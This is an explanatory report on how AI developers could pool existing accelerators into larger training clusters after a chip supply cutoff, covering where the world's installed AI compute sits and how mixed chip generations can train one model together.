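# Pooling existing AI chips into larger training clusters after new supply is cut off

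## What a training cluster is and what a supply cutoff changes

Developers train large AI models on clusters, in which thousands of specialised chips work on one model for weeks or months. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and most of that growth came from new chips, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. War, blockade, disaster or export controls could stop new chips from arriving. Developers who still wanted larger runs would then have to pool the chips already in place, using more of them in a single run.

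### Chips, clusters and runs

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are all accelerators. A server commonly holds eight accelerators. Very fast links, known as the scale-up network, connect the chips within a server or, in newer designs, across a whole rack. Nvidia's version is NVLink. A slower scale-out network of cards, cables and switches connects servers and racks into a cluster.

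According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had the most accelerators among leading systems in January 2019, with 27,648. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, built by the AI company xAI, which had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power.

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the cluster runs a batch of text through the model and measures the error in its predictions. It then calculates how to change each parameter to reduce that error (these values form the gradient), adjusts the parameters, and starts on the next batch. A training run is the process from the first batch to the last. Its size is measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP.

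### What sets the size of a run

Four quantities multiply to give that count:

**run size (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time**

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of a cluster's computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses. A chip's H100e is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on chips' specified peak speed and leaves out memory and network links, so two clusters with the same H100e can train at quite different speeds.

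"8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers in the calculation. Shorter numbers are less exact, but halving the length usually doubles the speed. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus performs 2×10²⁰ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or 10¹⁵ per chip. One H100e is therefore about 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second.

No cluster trains at its peak speed, and utilisation is the share of that speed that does useful training work. Engineers can calculate it without a meter on the chip by multiplying the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the cluster processes each second by the operations each token requires, then dividing by the peak (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, 2026). Each token requires roughly six operations per parameter, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks the six into a multiplication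 and an addition on the way forward through the model, and about twice that work on the way back. The guide suggests aiming for utilisation above 40%. It says lower figures occur because larger jobs lose more time to communication (10–15% at 64 GPUs) and to chips that stand idle while others finish (15–25% in one common arrangement).

Take one million H100e at 30% utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

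10⁶ × 2×10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 5×10²⁷ FLOP

That is about ten times the compute of the largest run on Epoch AI's public list, xAI's Grok 4, which used roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Yet a million H100e is only two-thirds of the capacity of the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million.

The 30% assumption may be too high. It is in line with Epoch AI's own figures, since dividing the institute's estimate of Grok 4's training compute by its estimate of 246 million H100-hours gives about 28% of 8-bit peak. But a developer that did all its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers would need 60% of the 16-bit peak to match it. Reflection, an American AI company, reached 21% of the 16-bit peak when it pretrained its Beam model on recent Nvidia hardware, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At that rate, the same million H100e would deliver a little under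 2×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about a third of what they would deliver under the 30% assumption.

### How the chips divide the work

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split the job across several chips. They can split it in several ways, each of which requires the chips to exchange different data at different intervals. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works out the traffic for a very small model of about 128 million parameters on eight GPUs.

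Data parallelism puts a complete copy of the model on each chip or group of chips and feeds each copy different text. The copies must synchronise before each update, combining their gradients so that they stay identical. Synchronisation is relatively infrequent, but the message is as large as the model, which means 256 megabytes in the example and about a terabyte for a model of 500 billion parameters.

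In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds several consecutive layers of the model. For instance, eight chips could each hold 12 of the 96 layers of OpenAI's GPT-3. Each chip sends its intermediate results only to the next chip, about 50 megabytes per batch in the example, and a similar amount of gradient data comes back. The next chip cannot begin until the results arrive, so chips sit idle at the start and end of each batch. Splitting the batch into smaller pieces reduces the idle time without changing the total traffic.

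Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer across chips, which must then combine their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. For the small model, that means a 50-megabyte exchange every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass, which only a scale-up network handles well.

Large runs use all of these at once. Engineers generally keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack and let the other two cross the scale-out network. Extra chips would therefore most naturally join a run as further copies of the model, in groups big enough to hold a whole copy. In the example, each GPU processes 65,536 tokens between synchronisations. With twice as many GPUs and the same overall batch, each would process half as many tokens, but the gradient message would be no smaller. Communication would take up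 a larger share of the time, and utilisation would fall. Doubling the chips would then less than double the training speed, unless the developer could also enlarge the batch without harming the model.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Everything so far describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. The model has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took an estimated 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. That is far less than a frontier run, one about as large as the largest of its time.

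In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model generates attempts at tasks such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic test or another model scores each attempt, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. For Beam, Reflection used 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning place different demands on a cluster. Generating attempts in reinforcement learning is inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers, and one attempt need not wait for another. Reflection ran the process asynchronously, so generation could continue while the model was still learning from earlier attempts. The chips generating attempts have to send off their results and receive new parameters from time to time, but they do not have to synchronise with one another at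 every step, as chips in pretraining do. Scattered or mismatched chips should therefore be easier to use in reinforcement learning, and the value of a pooled fleet will depend partly on how much of a run goes to each stage.

### Where past growth came from

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3×10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5×10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December. In 2024 Epoch estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Its November 2026 dashboard lists growth of fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, and another page on its site gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Many of the data points are outside estimates, but the estimated growth rate has been stable across several rounds of data.

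Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a frontier run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 41% of the growth and chip speed for 27%, so hardware accounts for about two-thirds and longer runs for the rest. Pilz and colleagues, who studied the leading clusters rather than training runs, found that the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year.

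Faster chips are by definition new. Developers could in principle get more chips by gathering up old ones, but sales have grown so quickly that the last two years of deliveries make up a large majority of all capacity, so most of what developers added must have been new.

Longer training runs can substitute for new hardware only temporarily. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and overtake the early starter. If recent trends continue, frontier runs would reach that limit around 2027. A cutoff would weaken this argument because developers would no longer gain better chips by waiting, though methods would still improve. Even so, extending a run from 100 days to nine months would make it only 2.7 times as long, and a developer can make that extension only once.

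Some of the recent growth in the largest training runs has come from concentrating computing capacity. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the pace of the largest runs. Longer runs account for part of the gap. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have also increased their computing capacity faster than the world as a whole. Much of the world's AI capacity is still outside the leading laboratories, and pooling would concentrate it further without any new supply.

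### What changes when deliveries stop

A supply cutoff is a sudden and lasting end, or near end, to deliveries of new accelerators. A war or an earthquake could cause a global cutoff by closing the few factories able to make advanced chips, and might also stop deliveries of network equipment. Export controls or a blockade could cut off a single country. Developers there might still buy domestic chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series in China, or rent capacity abroad, but their competitors would keep growing. The main question is how fast the frontier can still advance in a global cutoff, or how far behind the country will fall in a national one.

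Either form would take full effect only gradually. Delivered chips take time to install, so working capacity would keep rising for a while after the last shipment, then shrink slowly as chips failed.

A global cutoff fixes the speed and total number of chips in the run-size formula. A developer can still train for longer, raise utilisation, or pool chips, which means putting a larger share of the existing chips on one job.

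The simplest way to pool existing chips is to reassign them where they are, and a developer can start with its own. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, not counting the experiments that precede a run. OpenAI divided its computing capacity in 2025 roughly evenly between research and development, which includes training, and inference for its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer can also rent another company's chips in place, as Anthropic and Google now do with part of SpaceX's data center capacity. However, free chips may be scattered across a cluster, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that spreading a job at random over 512 GPUs can slow it two- to threefold through network congestion.

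When one site is too small, a developer can link several and train a single model across them. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already done this with several data center campuses. The chips stay where their power and cooling are, and the difficulty becomes the connection between sites, which has to carry the synchronisation traffic over a much longer distance.

The remaining option is to disconnect servers or whole racks, ship them, and install them next to others. This restores the short, fast links of a single cluster, but the chips are out of service during the move, and the receiving building needs spare power, cooling and network ports.

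If training runs grow fivefold a year, they become 25 times as large in two years and 125 times as large in three. After a cutoff, the stock of chips no longer grows, so most of any such increase would have to come from reassigning, linking and moving existing chips.

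## Where the installed accelerators are and who uses them

In early December 2026, the accelerators running worldwide had a combined capacity of roughly 35 million H100e. Pooling could draw on at most this capacity, plus any chips still awaiting installation. Five hyperscalers owned most of the installed capacity, and the five largest known sites held about an eighth of it.

### The size of the stock

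Chip companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they sell, so researchers estimate the number from revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales, the institute splits Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing among products using executives' remarks to investors, then divides each product's share by an estimated price. For Google's TPUs, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimates the price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin.

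Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. The figures from Epoch AI's model are 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so using Huang's figures would raise the estimate of Nvidia's total by about 0.9 million H100e, or 8%.

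The Amazon estimate was much less accurate. In January 2026, Epoch AI's dataset included an assumed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips for 2024 and 2025, with a note that the total was fairly certain to exceed 2 million. Amazon's own figure was 1.4 million deployed by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

By the end of 2025 the world's buyers had taken about 20 million H100e in all, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Sales in the last quarter of that year came to about 4.5 million, going by the shipments in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the largest AI chip sellers. Growth of 2.5-fold a year works out at 26% a quarter. If that pace held through the first three quarters of 2026, cumulative sales were:

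20 + 5.7 + 7.1 + 8.9 ≈ 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026

The same calculation gives 33 million for mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would take the roughly 12 million sold by mid-2025 to a similar figure, 31 million. Growth may have slowed during 2026. Epoch AI sees some sign of this, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. A slowdown would not change the total much. If sales had been growing only twofold a year, the total would still have reached 39 million by September.

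### From sale to operation

A chip may not start running until months after it is sold. Nvidia can book revenue when it sells to a server manufacturer, before a cloud company has received the server and installed it. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. In Epoch AI's model, the lag between sale and operation ranges from half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter.

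When sales grow this fast, the amount of compute running depends heavily on the lag between sale and operation. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter and 12 million if it was two. For early December 2026, the figures are about 39 million with a one-quarter lag and about 30 million with a two-quarter lag.

Epoch AI's data on individual sites point to a total within that range. Its list covers 96 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Four of the largest average about 1,080 H100e per megawatt, and at that density all 96 would hold some 16 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the list, the sites held 46% of the world's deployed capacity on 3 December, which implies a total of about 35 million. The 46% rests on the sales data, so this is not independent confirmation. The lag is uncertain and the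 sales estimates may also contain errors, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 50 million.

If sales kept growing at the same rate into early December, buyers had bought about 49 million H100e by then, of which about 14 million were not yet running. Installing all of those after a global cutoff would add 40% to the running stock, provided that buildings and power were ready.

### Which chips, and who owns them

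The Epoch AI dataset breaks down sales by chip type up to autumn 2025. The table corrects the Amazon entry to reflect the company's disclosure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips.

| Chips | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 6.4 | 37% |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200 and versions for China) | 4.6 | 27% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Google TPU | 3.1 | 18% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.1 | 6% |
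| AMD Instinct | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.7 | 4% |

About a third of the stock was therefore not Nvidia hardware. These totals ignore retirements, but that matters little because scrapping every A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, would remove only 2% of capacity.

The mix has since moved further towards recent chips. Nvidia sold about 790,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 and 127,000 a year later. If Hopper sales have stayed negligible, all Hopper chips together made up about 11% of the capacity sold by September 2026. TPUs have kept or increased their share. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e, twice that of the previous quarter.

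Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is about 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold. Google had roughly 5 million and Meta 2.3 million, which leaves about 7 million for the other three. Epoch AI attributes every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon, and omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which it says they produce in far smaller numbers.

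The remaining 29% was close to 6 million H100e. About 2 million of that was in China, and 0.6 million belonged to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. That leaves about 3 million for CoreWeave and other smaller cloud companies, and for businesses and institutions that run their own servers.

### Who uses them

Owners often rent out their chips, so usage differs considerably from ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta own a great deal, but their AI laboratories get only part of it. Epoch AI's median estimates of usage for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI.

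The five total 6.1 million, which is 38% of the running stock if the lag from sale to operation was one quarter and 51% if it was two. The best-supplied developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's capacity.

The estimates differ in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and the estimate based on that figure is close to the 1.64 million H100e calculated separately from its reported cloud spending. The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had. The 90% range for DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, because Google does not say exactly how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as search and advertising.

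These shares have probably risen since. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would roughly quadruple each company's computing capacity in a year. If both reached that level, they would now be using nearly 12 million H100e together, about a third of the running stock, compared with 18% at the end of 2025. A developer that already uses a larger share of the stock could add less by obtaining other companies' chips.

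### How much is at the largest sites

Few operators publish chip counts for their data centers, so Epoch AI estimates them largely from satellite images. Analysts identify the cooling units outside a building, count the units and their fans, and calculate how much heat they can remove. They use that figure to estimate the IT power. They then infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier, and divide the IT power by the power each chip draws, including its share of the server and network.

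Misidentifying the chip can cause a large error in the estimate of computing capacity. By Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, 100 megawatts would run about 48,000 Blackwell chips (121,000 H100e) or 115,000 Trainium2 chips (75,000 H100e). The power estimate is also uncertain, and Epoch AI expects it to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

In late November 2026 the five largest sites on Epoch AI's list were:

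| Site | Owner | Million H100e | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1.11 | 3.2% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1.02 | 2.9% |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 0.82 | 2.3% |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 0.77 | 2.2% |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | 0.64 | 1.8% |

They add up to 4.4 million H100e, or 12% of the stock. Epoch AI has also estimated Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100e, so even the best-known site's capacity is very uncertain.

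Only two sites exceed a million H100e, and they hold 6% of the stock, but a lower threshold for "frontier-scale" would include much more of it. The next table uses Epoch AI's June estimates of what each site would have running on 1 July 2026, when the total running stock was about 23 million H100e, calculated as above.

| Minimum size (H100e) | Sites | Combined capacity (million H100e) | Share of running stock |
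|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5 | 3.9 | 17% |
| 200,000 | 16 | 6.8 | 29% |
| 100,000 | 28 | 8.5 | 37% |
| No minimum | 42 | 9.4 | 41% |

Most of the gain comes from sites of 100,000 to 500,000 H100e. The 14 smallest sites together add only 4 percentage points, partly because of which sites Epoch AI looks for. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites, covering an estimated 44% of global capacity. It has since added ten more, which raised the estimate only to 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

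The top five sites' share fell from 17% to 12% between July and November, but part of the drop comes from revised estimates. In the June data, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio already had 760,000 H100e and was projected to reach a million by October. It is missing from November's top five, so Epoch AI must now put it below 640,000. Over a longer period, the capacity of the largest site has grown slightly faster than the total stock, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

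### Sites, clusters and jobs

A data center's capacity is only an upper limit on what one training run there could use. Epoch AI counts AI buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, and share a hardware owner or an operator, but it warns that the buildings may not be networked together. Its entry for Prometheus, for example, covers several separate sites.

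A million-H100e site might therefore contain one cluster, with every chip on the same scale-out network, or several. The capacity figure alone is not enough to tell which. If there are several, a developer would have to connect them before training one model on the whole site.

A single job uses fewer chips than its cluster holds, because the chips usually serve more than one purpose and sometimes more than one company. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and OpenAI and Microsoft both use Fairwater Atlanta. Reflection used chips equivalent to about 27,000 H100s for Beam's reinforcement learning. If xAI had spread Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours evenly over 100 days, the run would have needed about 100,000 H100s at a time, half of what the first Colossus held in February 2025 and 0.3% of the stock running today. More recent runs are probably much larger,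 though few developers say how many chips they use.

### The rest of the stock

More than half of the world's capacity, about 19 million H100e on the central estimate, is outside the 96 listed sites. Some of it is in larger facilities. Epoch AI generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and its coverage is thinner outside the United States. It also has trouble with Amazon's standard buildings, because they can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no cooling equipment visible from above. Epoch AI thinks the many sites below 100 megawatts could also add up to a significant amount.

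The general uses of chips outside the leading laboratories are better known than the amounts devoted to each. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's AI capacity goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 Meta split its capacity about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems, the models that choose posts and advertisements for each user. Meta has since shifted towards frontier AI. Smaller developers train their own language models, and many companies run openly available ones. Chips are also used for video generation, biology and robotics.

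Some of these chips would be much easier to pool than others. Meta trains frontier models itself, and many of its recommender chips are presumably in large data centers. The few million H100e at smaller cloud companies and institutions are split among many owners, so a developer would have to gather them a few thousand at a time.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, a third of which may have been smuggled in. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new capacity, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI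 Chip Owners explorer*.

China's known sites are small by American standards. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 80,000 H100e, or about 7% of Colossus 2's, and Alibaba's at Zhangbei had about 130,000 in January 2026. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a cutoff ended that access too, a Chinese developer could pool only chips from China's tenth of the world's stock, and much of that would come from two makers.

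## Training one model on chips of different generations

A developer who pooled chips from several sites or owners would soon have a mixture of generations and makers. Chips of different speeds can train one model together, and dividing the work suitably among them can preserve most of their combined speed. But most of the evidence comes from experiments with fewer than 200 chips.

### Why the slowest chip sets the pace

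In ordinary training, the chips cannot update the model until all of them have finished their part of the batch, so a chip that finishes early has to wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), a paper from a group at Google, points out that a brief slowdown or fault in one chip can stall the whole job. This can happen with chips of any age, but when generations are mixed, the same chips are late on every batch.

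Suppose a developer has 100 Blackwell chips and 100 H100s, and each batch contains 2,800 pieces of text. An H100 processes two pieces a second and a Blackwell chip, which is 2.5 times as fast, processes five. Leaving out the time for communication, the results are:

| Arrangement | Texts per Blackwell chip | Texts per H100 | Time per batch | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips alone | 28 | – | 5.6 s | 500 |
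| Both types, equal shares | 14 | 14 | 7 s | 400 |
| Both types, shares in proportion to speed | 20 | 8 | 4 s | 700 |

If every chip gets an equal share of the work, each Blackwell chip finishes in 2.8 seconds and then waits 4.2 seconds for the H100s. Training is a fifth slower than on the Blackwell chips alone, even though the developer is using twice as many chips. If each chip's share is proportional to its speed, all the chips finish together and their speeds add up.

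When the work is split equally, every chip in effect runs at the speed of the slowest. If the new chips are *r* times as fast as the old ones, adding old chips then helps only when there are more than *r* − 1 old chips for each new one. In the example, the developer would need more than 150 H100s to beat the 100 Blackwell chips alone.

### What differs from chip to chip

The table compares some of the main chips. The A100 and H100 figures come from *Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025), which used them to plan training on mixed Nvidia hardware, and the table adds the H100's 80-gigabyte version. The speed and memory figures for the Ascend chips come from *ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which did the same mainly for Huawei's chips. The other figures are the makers' ratings.

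| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Shortest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 16-bit |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 or 94 | 8-bit |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200) | 2,250–2,500 | 180–192 | 4-bit |
| Google TPU v5p | 459 | 95 | 16-bit |
| Google Ironwood (TPUv7) | 2,307 | 192 | 8-bit |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 96 | 8-bit |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 256 | 8-bit |
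| Huawei Ascend 910B2 | 376 | 64 | 16-bit |
| Huawei Ascend 910B4 | 280 | 32 | 16-bit |

Differences in speed are the easiest to balance, because a developer can give slower chips less work. Differences in memory are harder to balance. Yu and colleagues estimate that chips' computing power grew about 16-fold over the past five years, while their memory grew less than fivefold. The H100s that Guo and colleagues used were nearly three times as fast as A100s but had only about 15% more memory, so they could process nearly three times as much text in the same time but couldn't hold three times as many layers of the model.

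Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, matters less for training than for generating text. Training consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which reuse each number many times. To generate text, the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token, so bandwidth usually sets the speed (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

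Differences in the number formats that chips support can turn a moderate gap in speed into a large one. Training generally uses floating-point numbers, which can represent both very large and very small values. The H100 introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic to Nvidia's data center chips, and Blackwell added a 4-bit format, which its successor, Rubin, also supports. A chip that lacks a format can do the same multiplication with longer numbers, but more slowly. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 when both use 16-bit numbers, and 6.3 times as fast when the H100 switches to 8-bit ones. Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 when both use 8-bit numbers, and about five times as fast when Blackwell switches to 4-bit ones.

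The A100 is rated at about 0.3 H100e because it multiplies 8-bit integers quickly, but developers seldom train large models with integers. In a run that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, an A100 performs at only about half that rating.

Chips that round numbers differently calculate slightly different gradients. Guo and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic on every chip, and so did *TANGRAM* (Tao, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026), another study of mixed Nvidia hardware. So neither study tested whether a model trains equally well when some chips use 8-bit numbers and others use 16-bit.

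A cautious developer might run the whole job in the longest number format that any chip needs, but this could reduce the cluster's speed by more than the old chips add. At peak, 100 Blackwell chips perform about 500,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If the developer adds 100 A100s and runs everything in 16-bit, the total falls to about 281,000 trillion.

Communication software and the links between chips also limit the whole cluster. *HEXISEQ* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested servers in which NVLink carried 450 gigabytes per second between H100s and 300 between A100s, but the network between servers carried only 25. When chips exchange data in a ring, the slowest link delays every step. TPUs connect directly only to other TPUs. An Ironwood chip has six such links of 100 gigabytes per second each, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

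Nvidia users combine gradients with a library called NCCL. It assumes that all the GPUs are alike and works only with Nvidia's (Kumar, Temura and colleagues, 2025, *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure*). AMD has its own version, RCCL. Chips from two makers need a way to exchange data that both support, however the work is divided.

### Ways to divide the work

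The simplest remedy is to give faster chips a larger share of each batch of text, as in the worked example. Kumar and colleagues describe a batch of 24 sequences in which a group of H100s takes 16 and a group of A100s takes eight. When the groups combine their gradients, they must give each sequence equal weight, so the H100 group's average counts twice as much. Apart from rounding, the update is then the same as on a uniform cluster. Yu and colleagues checked this by training the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 for 2,000 steps on two versions of the Ascend 910B. The model's error curve stayed within about 0.1% of those from other training systems.

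A developer can divide a large batch very finely, and each group's memory needs depend little on how much text it processes in total. But each group must hold a complete copy of the model, so a group of small-memory chips may need more of them. Groups that split the model differently hold differently shaped pieces of the gradient, and rearranging those pieces before combining them adds some communication.

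In pipeline parallelism, the faster chips can hold more layers, but each layer is a large unit of work. If a 40-layer model runs in eight stages of five layers, adding one layer to a stage increases its work by 20%.

More layers also take more memory, and fast chips may not have enough. Yu and colleagues tested two earlier systems that balance work by moving layers. With a 175-billion-parameter model, the slowest chip took up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest, and up to 32% of the computing power went unused.

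Several techniques free up memory but slow the chips down. Chips can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, or move parameters to the server's main memory until they need them. In one test, Guo and colleagues cut memory use by 40% and speed by 20% this way.

The order of the stages also matters, because the early ones store intermediate results the longest. Tao and colleagues trained Mixtral, an openly available model with 47 billion parameters, on A100s and H100s. A batch took 23 seconds with their preferred arrangement and 54 seconds when the A100s ran the first stages.

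Tensor parallelism, which engineers already keep inside a server or rack, is the hardest method to spread across different chips. Kumar and colleagues count about 350 tensor-parallel exchanges per batch for a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs, compared with eight for pipeline parallelism and two for data parallelism. Tensor parallelism therefore works best within groups of identical, closely linked chips.

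Tao and colleagues call these groups islands. Their system, Tangram, sorts GPUs by speed, memory and links, then uses existing software to plan the work inside each island. It joins the islands as pipeline stages and gives each island as many layers as its speed and memory allow.

An even simpler rule is to put each type of chip in its own pipelines and balance the pipelines by adjusting their batch sizes. Yu and colleagues compared this rule with a full search for the best arrangement, using A100s and RTX 3090s, a type of gaming card. Training was equally fast with either method for two of the five models. For the other three, it was 1.17 to 1.36 times as fast with the full search.

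Islands of chips do not have to wait for one another at every training step. In the Google team's Decoupled DiLoCo method, each island trains its own copy of the model, and a central program periodically merges the copies. The program gives more weight to islands that have processed more text, and it can merge without waiting for a late island. A slow island therefore does not hold up the others, though a slow chip still holds up the rest of its island. The drawback is that the copies diverge between merges.

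Older chips can also do work outside the synchronised training job, such as testing finished versions of the model, running small experiments or generating attempts for reinforcement learning. Generating attempts suits them fairly well because producing text depends heavily on memory bandwidth. An 80-gigabyte A100 has about 60% of the H100's bandwidth but only 32% of its 16-bit speed.

### What the experiments found

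Four of the projects built software for dividing work among unequal chips. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses how to get the two makers' chips to exchange data at all.

| Study | Chips | Model size (billion parameters) | Baseline | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues (Zorse) | 20 H100s and A100s; 64 and 128 mostly older Nvidia GPUs | 7–65 | Best of three other systems | 1.03–2.6 times baseline |
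| Tao and colleagues (Tangram) | Up to 32 Nvidia GPUs, from T4 to H100 | 2.4–47 | Other systems for mixed GPUs | Up to 2.3 times baseline |
| Liang and colleagues (HexiSeq) | 8–16 H100s and A100s | 3–13 | Best method using equal shares | 1.11 times baseline on average, 1.19 at most |
| Yu and colleagues (ETH) | Up to 1,024 Ascend 910Bs of two versions | 0.35–175 | Two other systems for mixed chips | 1.2–2.0 times baseline |
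| Hu and colleagues | 8 Nvidia H200s and 8 AMD MI325Xs | 7 and 8 | Server with 8 H200s | 94% and 98% of baseline, apparently per chip |

The larger ratios in the table are a poor measure of how much mixing chips slows training, because they compare two pieces of software for mixed hardware. Tangram was also 3.1 times as fast as its rival Metis on a cluster of identical T4s, because it used memory better. It is more useful to compare a mixed cluster with its parts.

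Zorse trained a 65-billion-parameter model on four H100s and 16 A100s at 5,239 trillion operations per second. The 16 A100s could not have reached that speed alone, even at their full combined rating of 4,992 trillion. The mixed cluster ran at 63% of its peak, although this figure includes arithmetic that the chips repeated to save memory. Guo and colleagues also found that each type of GPU was about as efficient in the mixed cluster as in a cluster of only that type.

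Performance was much worse on the weakest cluster, which had 128 older GPUs split between two regions. With a 33-billion-parameter model, it reached only 15% of its peak performance, though that was twice the figure for the best competing system.

Tao and colleagues added older chips to a job one group at a time. Four A100s took 32 seconds to process a batch, and adding eight V100s, from an Nvidia generation released in 2017, cut that to 20 seconds. The larger cluster was 1.6 times as fast, rather than the 1.8 times expected from the chips' rated speeds, so the V100s contributed about three-quarters of their rated speed. Adding four more V100s with half as much memory brought no improvement. Tangram left them idle because slow communication between servers would have cancelled out their contribution.

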